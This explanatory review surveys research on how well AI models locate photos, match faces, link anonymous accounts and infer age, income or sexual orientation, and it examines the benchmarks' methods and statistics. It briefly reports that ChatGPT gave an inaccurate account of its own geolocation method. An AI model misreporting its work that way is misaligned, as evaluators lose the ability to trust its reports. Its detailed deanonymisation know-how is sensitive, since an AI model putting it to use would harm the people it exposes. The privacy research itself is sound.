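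Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid piecework, 268 people without expertise guessed the locations, with internet search allowed. They came within 564 m on 6.0% of photos, compared with 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.4% for GPT-5 with one guess each. With three guesses, GPT-5 reached 22.0%. Using the models also took almost no human effort. But workers paid by the task have little reason to persist, and a motivated intruder would probably do better than 6%, so the models' advantage over a determined amateur may be smaller than these results suggest.

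The models did worst on the riskiest photos. The share of guesses within 564 m of the true location fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points at level 3. For reflections it was 3.5%. Luo and colleagues take this steady decline as a sign that their levels are sound, since riskier photos are also harder to locate. The result is mildly reassuring for someone worried about being found at home, because a residential street offers fewer decisive clues than a city centre.

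*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a way to alter photos so that models misplace them, reports a later test on unaltered photos from a subset of DoxBench. GPT-5 placed 20.0% of them within 1 km of the correct location, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23.3%. Every answer that either model gave was within 200 km. Recognising the right part of California was evidently easy, which supports the view that a score should give little credit for it.

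### Why one model scores 61% on one test and 12% on another

In 2025, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four collections of photos. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images within 1 km on GPTGeoChat, a collection made to resemble what people post on social media, and 19% on Im2GPS3k. On 500 street-view images from around the world, it placed only 11.6% even within 100 km.

The main reason for the 61% is probably that about 85% of the GPTGeoChat images contain text. A model can often locate a photo by reading a restaurant's name above its door and recalling where the restaurant is. Zhang and Cheng's results also suggest that text helps. In their panoramas, stations and bus stops led to the smallest errors, followed by writing. The panoramas also came from within 10 km of the centres of large cities, which helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of them within 1 km while GPT-4.1 did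 so poorly on street views from everywhere.

People do post photos with shop signs in them, so the 61% reflects a real risk, but it doesn't apply to somebody who has carefully cropped out every sign. Anthropic, Bellingcat, and Luo and colleagues each tested less selected outdoor photos and found that the best models located around one in five to within a kilometre or less. The tests used different models and photos, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. An evaluator could show how much legible text matters by reporting results separately for photos with and without it.

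Privacy International's February 2026 report also presents test results. It comes from a joint project with the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology, where Grainge and colleagues work, so it is better to treat the two sets of results as one body of evidence. The report adds that stalkers, police forces and social media platforms might use models to locate photos. Platforms could infer where their users are from their pictures and make money from that information. This would not require high precision, since knowing a user's city is already very useful to advertisers.

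Accuracy also varies with where in the world a photo was taken. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called EarthWhere, part of which uses photos from online videos in which people solve location puzzles step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search came within 1 km on 65.6% of the photos from YouTube, which mostly show Europe and America, and on 6.4% of those from the Chinese site Bilibili, which mostly show China. Qian and colleagues attribute this gap to regional bias in the models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the puzzles on one site may also be harder than those on the other. The Bilibili set was also small, so one photo changes its score by about two percentage points.

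If the regional gap is real, a worldwide average overstates the exposure of people in some countries and understates it in others. Another drawback of the puzzle videos is that their makers chose photos that somebody could solve, whereas the student in the dormitory room didn't choose a photo that way.

### What search and other tools add

The evidence is mixed on whether web search helps models locate photos. In EarthWhere, search raised the share of YouTube photos that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within 1 km of the correct location from 58.1% to 65.6%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini went from 27.1% to 52.7%. OpenAI's o3 hardly changed. Since the puzzle videos are public and reveal their answers, models with search might have found some solutions directly. On another part of the test, where models chose the right country from four options and the images contained little worth looking up, search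 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average and by 13.2 points for GPT-4o.

The Paper's fact-checkers noticed that search can do harm, because a model that starts with a wrong idea of the place keeps collecting material that supports it. They think reasoning from the landscape works better when the picture shows only mountains, plants and a coastline. They also found that the models' accounts of their own methods were unreliable. After the test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not actually matched the terrain in Google Earth. Evaluators should find out which tools a model used by checking the log of its actions instead of asking it.

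The agent in *GEO-Detective* runs on o3 and can search the web for similar pictures. On 349 photos that the researchers classed as difficult, o3 alone named the right country for 35.5% and the right city for 9.7%, compared with 40.1% and 11.7% for the agent. The share of "unknown" answers changed more, falling from 45.8% with o3 alone to 22.6% with the agent.

For every 100 difficult photos, the agent answered 23 more than o3 did but named the right country for only about 5 more. About 65% of o3's answers named the right country, compared with 52% of the agent's. The tools mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers. The extra answers still help a stalker who can check each one, because they give him more leads, but they are worse for the people who live at the wrong addresses.

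On moderately difficult photos, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone, apparently because similar-looking places misled it. On DoxBench, all the systems tested usually got the city right less than 24% of the time. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which were worse at using tools than current ones. Bellingcat is developing its own tools for AI agents and reports promising early results.

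Vendors claim much higher accuracy. GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km, more than three times GPT-4.1's result on the same photos. But those photos have been public for years and come from 198 photographers, so a service with a large enough image library may already hold pictures of the same places by the same people. In The Paper's test, GeoSeer had the highest total, though far fewer of its guesses fell within 1 km than within 25 km.

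### Rooms

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outdoor photos, and Anthropic limits its claim to them. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which tests a way of protecting photos from location guesses, uses 525 everyday outdoor photos from six world regions. Luo and colleagues included some indoor public places but left out private interiors, because collecting those photos would have intruded on residents. When rating how hard each photo was, *GEO-Detective* deducted points for indoor scenes because they offer fewer clues.

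A model working from general knowledge probably can't get an address from a photo of a bedroom. The photo may show the shape of the sockets, a radiator and a view of a wall, which might reveal the country but seldom the street. A tool with a large collection of interior photos with known addresses, such as property listings, which often stay online after the sale, only has to match the room. That lookup could lead straight to one front door, even if no model in Anthropic's test could locate the same photo. A low score on photos of rooms therefore shows only that a model can't infer the address, and the student in the dormitory can't know whether somebody's database already has a picture of the same room.

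## Can models work out who a person is?

Someone with a photo of a stranger may care more about who the stranger is than where it was taken. Suppose Nadia, a nurse, posts anonymously about her panic attacks and once includes a selfie. A user could try face matching by asking a model whether the selfie shows the same woman as a staff photo on a hospital website. Account linking is possible even without the selfie, since a user might notice that the anonymous account mentions the same knee injury and deaf dog as a climbing account in Nadia's own name. A user with no candidate in mind could give a model everything the anonymous account has posted and ask it to search the web for the writer.

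Researchers score face matching by how often a model mistakes two people for the same person and how often it fails to recognise the same person in two photos. For linking and naming, they mostly use precision, the share of the model's claims that are right, and recall, the share of the true links or people that it found. A model can usually raise its precision by abstaining when the evidence is weak, but this lowers its recall.

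### Two photos, or one photo and a whole town

In one-to-one matching, a system judges whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face. In one-to-many matching, it compares one photo with a collection of named faces. An error rate that seems low for a single pair can produce many false matches in a search. If a system wrongly accepts 0.01% of pairs of different people, a search through photos of a town's 200,000 residents returns about 20 wrong faces. At 8.5%, it returns about 17,000.

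Both rates come from published tests. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that dedicated face-recognition systems recognised over 98% of genuine pairs while wrongly accepting 0.01% of the others. The 8.5% is the equal error rate of an open VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), meaning it wrongly rejected 8.5% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepted 8.5% of false ones. A stricter setting would shorten the list, but many VLMs don't allow one because they give the same few similarity scores to nearly every pair. One model used only two scores, and only four of those tested could reach a false-match rate of 0.1%.

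*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 open models could tell if two photos showed the same person. Half the pairs in each collection did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Six models did no better than that on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the best-known collection. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the best average, with a dedicated face recognition system.

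| Pairs of photos | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| White faces | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| African faces | 60.4% | 98.3% |

The VLM did worst on African faces, a gap that an average across all groups would hide. The photo collections' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models. In an earlier study, ChatGPT scored 93.5% on LFW, but there seem to be no comparable published figures for the leading models of 2026.

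The gap may be closing. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested four newer open VLMs on 200,000 pairs from LFW. They then had two of the models score each pair and explain their scores. A third model made the final decision using those results and the photos. The combination beat three dedicated systems. However, the dedicated systems saw small, tightly cropped faces, while the VLMs saw larger images that included the surroundings. VLMs do better with some background, and two photos from the same press conference share a backdrop that a model could match instead of the face. The models were instructed to ignore the background, but an evaluator can't be sure that they did. It makes little difference to Nadia whether a model matches her face or the curtains behind her, but an evaluator needs to know which it used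 to judge whether cropping out the curtains would help.

The number of photos matters too. Several models that did reasonably well on a collection with about 20 images or video frames per person had equal error rates of around 35% on another with fewer than four. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* attributes the difference to the number of images, because averaging over many comparisons partly cancels out the models' errors. The collections differ in other ways, but a person with a large public album is probably easier to match than one with a single profile picture.

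### Celebrities and strangers

Most face collections consist largely of celebrities and people in the news, because their photos are easy to find and label. This is a problem for measuring how well models identify private people, because a model may be able to match two photos of a film star by recognising the star in each, without comparing the faces.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match faces better when they recognise the person. They showed models a face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person. Some faces were of celebrities the model could recognise, and the rest were of invented people. All were East Asian men, so that the models couldn't rely on sex or ethnicity, and the same image generator produced the new poses for both groups. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83.9% of the time on celebrities and 65.7% on invented people.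 The smallest version of the model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 77.1% and 41.1%, where guessing would give 25%.

The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the images directly. For the smallest model, this would have picked the right stranger about 71% of the time, far more often than its answers did. The model had apparently encoded much of what it needed to tell strangers apart but could not use it without a name to attach. Unfamiliar shapes caused the same difficulty, and further training closed much of the gap. A poor score on strangers' faces is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do after retraining.

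Recall also varies between models and with how famous a person is. InternVL3.5, another open model, failed to recognise most of the celebrities. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested image-generating models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages. The more views a person's page had, the more likely the models were to produce the right face, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53. These models are not VLMs, but the result suggests that there is no sharp cutoff between people a model can recall and people it can't. Evaluators should therefore check each test subject for recall, including people like the shopkeeper known to a whole town.

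### Ten faces that a model learned

Someone who has named photos of a person can also train an open model to recognise that person. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, March 2026) showed this with LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023. The researchers trained it further on labelled photos of ten people, drawn from sets of about 25 photos each, and then tested it on other photos of the same people. It gave the right identity in 94% of cases when the user asked only for a description and in 95% when the user asked about the person directly. In other versions of the test, the model learned who a person's partner, colleagues or friends were, or what the person owned.

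This differs from identifying a stranger, because somebody already had to know the names. It is one-to-many matching against a list of ten, so guessing would be right a tenth of the time, and dedicated face recognition can do it without retraining a VLM. The new risk is mostly that the names end up inside a model that anyone can download and query.

The success rates also cover only the ten people the model had learned, and an evaluator would want to know how it responds to strangers. In trials with heavily blurred photos, the model tended to repeat what it had learned whatever the picture showed, so it might well give strangers one of the ten names.

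Miao and colleagues ran these tests mainly to try out a defence that alters photos in ways people can't see but that disrupt this kind of training. The model's success fell to between 2% and 7% when every training photo was protected, but was still 51% to 66% when 80% of them were. Nadia could protect all her own photos and still be exposed through an album on a friend's account.

### Forty people who don't exist

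Researchers can avoid exposing real people by inventing the subjects, as Sun and colleagues did in MultiPriv. It has 1,119 images of private material, such as identity cards and medical records, and 40 synthetic people, each with ten images and a written profile. Its nine tasks are in English and Chinese. In four, the model must notice, read or locate private details in an image. In the other five, it must connect details with a person, for instance by judging whether two images show the same individual or by choosing the name that goes with a face from a set of identity records.

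Of the more than 50 models in the study, 18 were tested on linking private details to individuals, and 11 of those scored above 0.80 out of 1. The headline result confusingly summarizes this as 60% of widely used VLMs being able to make such links with up to 80% accuracy. The highest score was 0.874, for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. An open model an eighth of its size scored 0.871, so a user wouldn't need expensive hardware.

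Sun and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. GPT-5 scored only 0.46 largely because it refused about 45% of the questions; it was right on 91% of those it answered. The 0.46 score reflects what a user would have got from GPT-5 at the time, while the 91% is closer to what the model could do, although the questions it answered may have been the easier ones.

Many of the tasks are closer to reading than to inference. One sample question shows a bank card and a list of four people with their card numbers, so the model only has to read the number and find it on the list. Another shows a medical report that names a patient and asks for the patient's address, which appears on a vehicle licence in the same name. A model that can do this is useful to anybody who has obtained a folder of someone's documents, but Nadia's anonymous account contains no such documents.

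The bank card task also seems quite small. Its English scores are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 questions, and nine models tied at 26 out of 27. One question changes a score by nearly four percentage points, so the rankings near the top mean little.

One advantage of testing on synthetic people is that no model can have read about them. But an invented person's documents are consistent by design, while real people move house, change their names and post photos of other people's dogs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and less complete. A test with 40 people, like any test on a small group, also can't show how often a model would pick the wrong person in a city.

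### Linking accounts in two invented protest movements

Anthropic tested a harder version of account linking on simulated data. Models wrote the social media activity of two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, spread over WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. Across 200 tasks, a model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into those of interest to an investigator, their close associates and bystanders. The researchers made some tasks harder by adding accounts and reducing the evidence that connected them.

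Claude Mythos Preview linked accounts best at every level of difficulty. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented protesters were more careful. It matched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 at sorting people into categories. The easy and medium results probably matter more than the ranking at the top, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and most people take no special care to keep their accounts apart.

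Anthropic scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose one model finds half of the true links, and 90% of the links it reports are correct. Another finds 90% of the true links, but only half of the links it reports are correct. Both have an F1 of 0.64, because F1 weights precision and recall equally. The first model would miss many protesters, while the second would link many accounts to the wrong people, whom the police might then visit. It therefore makes sense to report precision and recall alongside F1.

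The researchers consider the results suggestive of differences between models, not a measure of real-world performance. The simulated posts contain repetitive, artificial phrasing, which could make linking easier than it should be if a persona's accounts repeat the same odd expressions, or harder if everyone sounds alike. The design also made a perfect score very unlikely because some accounts, as in reality, had too little evidence to connect them. An F1 well below 1 may therefore be close to the best possible.

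### 226 names out of 338

The strongest evidence about real people comes from Lermen and colleagues, who worked only with text. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. These links established each user's true identity. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, but left in details such as employers, universities and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

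The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67% recall). It gave a wrong name for 25 and abstained on nearly all the others, so its precision was 90% (226 of 251). Recall was lower on Reddit, where the agent named 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice at 90% precision.

People who put their LinkedIn page in their profile are not trying to hide, and they have probably left more clues in their posts than Nadia has. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran the agent on 33 redacted interviews published by Anthropic, in which the scientists interviewed did expect to be anonymous. The agent found 9 of the scientists, at 82% precision. Nobody could confirm these matches for certain, so the researchers judged them by hand. The agent refused or abstained in 22 cases, but the published count does not separate the two. An evaluator would want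 separate counts, because a different model may not refuse.

Lermen and colleagues then searched in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, as an employer might when looking for an employee's anonymous posts. Here the system gave each match a confidence rating, and the researchers could set the minimum rating required for an answer.

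| Required precision | Right accounts per 1,000 people | Wrong accounts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 542 | 60 |
| 99% | 451 | 5 |

Raising precision from 90% to 99% removes 55 wrong answers, but also 91 right ones. A mass profiler might not want the stricter setting, but someone who intends to confront a particular employee presumably would, and would still have a 45.1% chance of finding the account.

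Most of that success came from a language model's reasoning about the candidates. Software that only looked for similar profiles reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and a method adapted from older work on structured data reached 0.1%. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%. The researchers take this as some evidence that the model wasn't just remembering Hacker News from its training, although they suspect it had seen the site.

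Accounts are much easier to match when they share more material. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose accounts had ten or more in common.

### More people to confuse her with

The system's recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 45% among a million and 27% among 100 million. The last pool is more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, so that estimate deserves about as much trust as the long extrapolations from the scaling law for identification.

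Recall is less stable at 99% precision, the strictest setting, than at 90%. In the run that varied the pool, recall at 99% precision among all 89,000 accounts was 33.0%, compared with 45.1% in the main experiment. Only a handful of wrong answers determine the threshold at 99% precision, so two or three of them can change recall substantially.

### When the person may not be there at all

All 987 LinkedIn users in the main experiment had a Hacker News account, but most people don't. If an employer searched for the accounts of a thousand ordinary employees, most of them wouldn't have one, and each search could produce a wrong match.

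Let π be the share of people searched for who have an account in the pool. Of these, the system finds the right account for a share T and a wrong one for a share W. Among people with no account, it names one anyway for a share U. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)U).

In the main experiment π was 1, so U had no effect. At 99% precision, T was 45.1%, so W must have been about 0.46%, since 45.1 / (45.1 + 0.46) is 99%. If the chance of a wrong match stays at 0.46% per search whether or not the person has an account, only the right answers become rarer as π falls.

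| People who have an account | Right per 1,000 searches | Wrong per 1,000 searches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 451 | 4.6 | 99% |
| One in 10 | 45 | 4.6 | 91% |
| One in 100 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.45 | 4.6 | 9% |

If one in ten of the people searched for has an account on the site, 99% precision falls to about 91%, even though the system hasn't changed. If one in a hundred does, half of the accounts it returns belong to somebody else. The user can't see this, because the system reports each match with the same confidence as before.

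U could be higher or lower than 0.46%. A system may find it easier to abstain when no candidate is close, or it may pick the nearest lookalike because the right account isn't there to outrank it. Lermen and colleagues therefore measured U directly, in an experiment that split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half. They added about 5,000 people whose later half was missing from the pool. They report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

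The test was too small to establish that claim. In a million such searches, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only one wrong match in the whole million. A test with 5,000 unmatched people can't detect an error rate that low, so the researchers must have seen no wrong matches at this setting. But the true rate could still be as high as about 600 per million, which would put precision under 2%. The result supports the view that the system makes few mistakes about people who have no match, but it doesn't show that anyone could search a whole platform for a few rare targets and trust the answers.

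A stalker may get higher precision, because he may already know that the woman he is looking for has an account. In that case his π is close to 1, and the figures from the main experiment roughly apply. Evaluators should therefore report T, W and U separately so that readers can work out the precision for the situation that concerns them.

### What would photos add?

No published study seems to measure how much photos help a model name real private individuals. Lermen and colleagues gave their system no images. MultiPriv combines pictures with text, but its people are invented and its pictures include their identity documents. Anthropic's researchers reported their linking results on simulated posts, and the face-matching tests contain no posts.

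Indirect evidence suggests that photos would help models identify people. The best models place about one outdoor photo in five within a kilometre of where it was taken, and location is among the most useful facts for narrowing a list of candidates. Jiang and colleagues' work on location tests showed that a person's photos resemble one another in camera, habits and region, so software might link two accounts through their pictures even when no face appears. If a face does appear, a user can run it through a dedicated face recognition system, so the VLM's own weakness at recognising strangers no longer matters. Most models decline to name a person from a face, but they can still read the name on a lanyard.

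Photos could also lower precision. A model may misread a blurred bank logo on a mug and then search among the wrong people, a mistake it is less likely to make when a Hacker News user writes "I work at a bank." To find out which effect is larger, a researcher could run the same accounts through the same system three times, with the text alone, the photos alone and both together. Each run would need the same pool of candidates and the same people with no match in it, because changing either could affect precision more than the photos do.

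## What can a single photo reveal about age, income, occupation or beliefs?

Someone who already knows Nadia's name may care more about her income or health than about finding her accounts. A photo of her desk could suggest her age, her job and whether she lives with a partner, even if she never posts a selfie. Most attempts to measure such guesses build on the study by Tömekçe and colleagues that opened with the dormitory room.

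### 554 labels from strangers' photos

For one dataset, researchers drew photos at random from 48 Reddit communities about subjects such as desks, house plants, cats and motorcycles. They looked at each photo without the rest of the poster's profile, with no time limit and web search allowed. They recorded whichever of eight attributes they could reliably work out and rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 5. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels on about 280 photos, according to *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares several such datasets. Only 54 of the labels came from photos that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection.

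GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | Same category |
| Place of the photo | 92 | 79.3% | At least the right country |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | An age range that overlaps the label's by more than half |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | Same one of five bands |
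| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% | At least the right country |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | Same one of six levels |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | Same or nearly the same job |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | Partner or no partner |

GPT-4V was still right on 76.4% of the 500 labels from photos with nobody in them. This was the study's most important result because earlier tests of attribute recognition used almost only pictures of people. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, was right on 66.4% of all labels.

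Google's Gemini-Pro identified the owner's sex correctly only 52.3% of the time, close to chance, though it beat GPT-4V at identifying where photos were taken. It often replied that nobody could tell the owner's sex without a person in the picture. That answer is defensible for a photo of an empty room, but the researchers counted it as a mistake.

The researchers worked out the labels at difficulty levels 1 to 3 by reasoning alone, and GPT-4V's accuracy on these fell from 85% at level 1 to 73% at level 3. Its accuracy rose to 78% at level 4 and 83% at level 5, where the researchers had needed a web search. Nearly all the labels at those two levels were locations, and GPT-4V got most of them right without searching, using what it had learned in training.

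### What the 77.6% leaves out

The researchers recorded about a quarter of the 2,240 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 280 photos) and skipped any photo from which they could infer nothing. GPT-4V's 77.6% accuracy therefore shows that when a careful person can infer a fact, the model usually infers the same one, but not how often an ordinary photo reveals personal information.

A user who asks about all eight attributes may also get answers for the three-quarters of facts that a person couldn't infer. If the model is right about 40% of those and 78% of the rest, it would be right 49% of the time overall, and the user would have no reliable way to tell which answers are well founded. Testing only the facts that labellers could infer may also hide some of the model's ability, since a model may notice things that no labeller would.

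The researchers checked the labels against the comments, but removed only those that the comments contradicted and kept those that the comments never addressed. Few people discuss their salary on a forum about house plants, so many of the income labels are probably just the labellers' estimates. GPT-4V's score of 46.3% on income therefore partly measures how often its guesses match the labellers' guesses, and the low score may reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the model.

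The location scores depend heavily on counting a guess as correct if it names the right country. When the label named a city or state and the researchers required the model to match it, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 58.4% for where the poster lived, and from 79.3% to 34.8% for where the photo was taken. Under this stricter rule, the overall score would be about 66%. Letting the model zoom in raised the two stricter location scores to about 65% and 39%.

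The study gives no control baseline, and it doesn't report how many posters were men or how many fell into each income band. Forums about keyboards and motorcycles probably attract more men than women. If 70% of the labelled posters were men, always answering "male" would score 70%, and the model's gain over that baseline would be 0.82, which is still large. But if 46% of the posters were in the most common income band, its gain on income would be zero. Marital status had only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time, and the model's gain was at most 0.38. With 26 labels, the margin of error is about 18 points, so GPT-4V may have done hardly better than guessing.

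### Newer models and profile pictures

No one seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer models. The researchers kept their photos and labels private to protect the people who posted them, so other groups have had to build their own tests.

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 263 X accounts whose owners had posted about their birthdays, then showed models more and more of each account. The first row of the table is calculated from their counts of users in each group.

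| What the model saw | Age group | Gender | Race or ethnicity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (commonest answer) | 24% | 56% | 34% | 6% |
| Names only | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Names, self-description and three posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| The same and the profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

The picture improved every score, but most of the information was already in the text. The model got gender right for 94% of people from their name alone. The effect of the picture is hard to isolate, because the researchers used GPT-5 for the text and switched to the older GPT-4o when they added pictures. Their annotators had also judged race mainly from selfies, so in the last row the model had much the same evidence as the annotators. If a user identified with a group that the selfie doesn't suggest, a correct answer from the model would be marked wrong.

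*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 500 invented social media users, whose true attributes were therefore known. The models were asked to infer 12 attributes from the users' posts and pictures. GPT-4o, which was also one of the six models tested, and a version of Qwen scored the answers from 0 to 100. Adding pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9, and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. Random guessing would score about 50 on sex, so the models probably often gave no answer when they had only text. With pictures, their score for sex was about 43 points above chance, compared with 74 points above the text-only score.

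Income was again the hardest attribute. All the models scored below 6, and in a smaller comparison, 20 computer science students scored zero even though they could use search engines and language models. A photo probably usually shows what somebody bought, not what they earn. A new motorcycle, for example, could belong to a surgeon or to a student with a large loan.

### Agreement between models is not accuracy

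Photos where models agree with one another but disagree with people can also help reveal omissions in human labels. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested three open VLMs on 8,000 photos from an older collection called VISPR. The models labeled each of 67 private attributes as present or absent in each photo. A label of "present" for age group means that the photo gives some idea of a person's age, but it doesn't specify the age. The test therefore measures whether models detect that a photo contains private information, which is a step before inferring that information.

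The models rarely missed an attribute that the human annotators had marked, but they reported many that the annotators had not. VISPR's three annotators had each checked about 7,000 photos against a very long list of attributes, so they were bound to miss some. The models agreed with one another most about age group, gender, hair colour, spectators and partly visible faces. For each of these attributes, Hrynenko and colleagues then inspected 50 photos where all three models had reported it and the annotator hadn't.

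| Attribute | Share of disputed photos where the models were right |
|---|---|
| Spectators | 70% |
| Age group | 64% |
| Partly visible face | 40% |
| Hair colour | 22% |
| Gender | 18% |

The models often identified age groups that a tired person had missed. They were nearly always wrong about gender in the disputed photos, often because they had assigned a gender to a statue, a drawing or a doll. All three models made the same mistake, so a vote among them would not have corrected it.

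When models write the answers for a test, the test can reward other models for sharing their assumptions. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks on social media, covers attributes including sexual orientation and immigration status. Three language models label each attribute, and the majority label is used as the correct answer. That label is probably right about a woman's orientation if she has written about her wife. If she has written nothing that indicates her orientation, the label reflects what the three models assume about women like her, and a fourth model can score well by making the same assumption.

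### What faces are supposed to show

Evidence about religion, politics, health and sexual orientation is more limited. Tömekçe and colleagues deliberately left out race and mental health. Some of the health information in MultiPriv, the test on 40 synthetic people, comes from medical records, which a model can read rather than infer. For the invented users in Li and colleagues' study, adding pictures raised the average score only from about 35 to 43 for health and from 49 to 53 for religion. The study gives no baseline for either score, and guessing the most common religion in each user's country might have scored well.

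Inferences from faces are the most disputed. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, recall the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who claimed to recognise types of criminal by their features, and the Nazi officials who measured skulls and noses to sort people by race. Machine learning revived the idea of judging people by their features. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that software given dating-site photos of one gay and one straight person picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Kosinski later reported 72% accuracy in the same kind of test with a liberal and a conservative.

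These figures measure how often the software chooses correctly between two people when one of them is known to be gay or liberal. Classifying a single photo is harder. If the software's scores follow a bell curve in each group, 81% accuracy on pairs corresponds to labelling about 73% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it would label 37 of the gay men and about 255 of the straight men as gay. About seven in eight of those labels would be wrong.

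Critics argue that the software detects grooming, pose and setting rather than anything fixed in the face. People choose dating photos to attract a particular kind of partner, so beards, make-up and camera angles may differ between groups for social reasons. When John Leuner repeated the experiment in 2019 with new dating-site photos, a model that saw only heavily blurred pictures was still right about 63% of the men and 72% of the women. This suggests that the model relied on colour and lighting rather than bone structure. But Leuner also found that the predictions barely changed when the same person altered their make-up, glasses or head angle, which counts against the simplest version of the criticism.

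Whether the signal comes from the jaw or the haircut matters less for privacy, because a snoop can use either, but it matters a great deal for whether a result holds in other settings. Software that relies on how people present themselves on one American dating site may fail on passport photos, in another country or ten years later. Accuracy on dating photos is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a photo from a family barbecue.

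Datta and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT models consistently declined to say whether the person in a single portrait was gay, but image generators from the same companies usually complied when asked to redraw a face so that the person looked gay or straight. Separate software could then tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% for two batches of the same kind. The differences were mostly in skin and hair, and hair mattered much more in women's pictures than in men's. When the researchers asked models to invent a character from each picture, the models more often gave the "gay" versions jobs in fashion or theatre.

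All the main experiments used artificial faces, so they don't test whether anybody can recognise a real gay person. They do show that the models have learned a consistent stereotype. The models' refusals may therefore hide a prejudice that could still affect their answers to less direct questions.

### Telling evidence from stereotype

Nearly every inference from a photo relies on a correlation, including the one from the Packers logo to Wisconsin. The useful distinction is whether the inferred fact caused the clue. An insulin pen is on the table probably because someone in the household needs insulin, whereas a person's salary doesn't determine their skin colour, even if average salaries differ between groups.

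How far a clue should move a guess depends on how much commoner it is among people with the attribute, and on how common the attribute is to begin with:

odds after seeing the clue = odds before × (how common the clue is with the attribute / how common it is without it).

If 5% of men are gay and a certain style of beard is twice as common among gay men as among other men, seeing the beard raises the probability that a man is gay from 5% to about 9.5%. A model that says "probably gay" on that evidence would be wrong about nine times out of ten. If 1% of people use insulin and an insulin pen is 200 times as common in their kitchens as in other people's, seeing a pen in someone's kitchen raises the probability that they use insulin from 1% to about 67%. The pen supports the inference, but it would still belong to someone else about a third of the time.

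Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on a stereotype. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photos of people in six occupations and used an image editor to change only the apparent race and gender of the face. This produced ten versions of each photo with the same clothes, pose and background, so any difference in a model's answers should come from the face.

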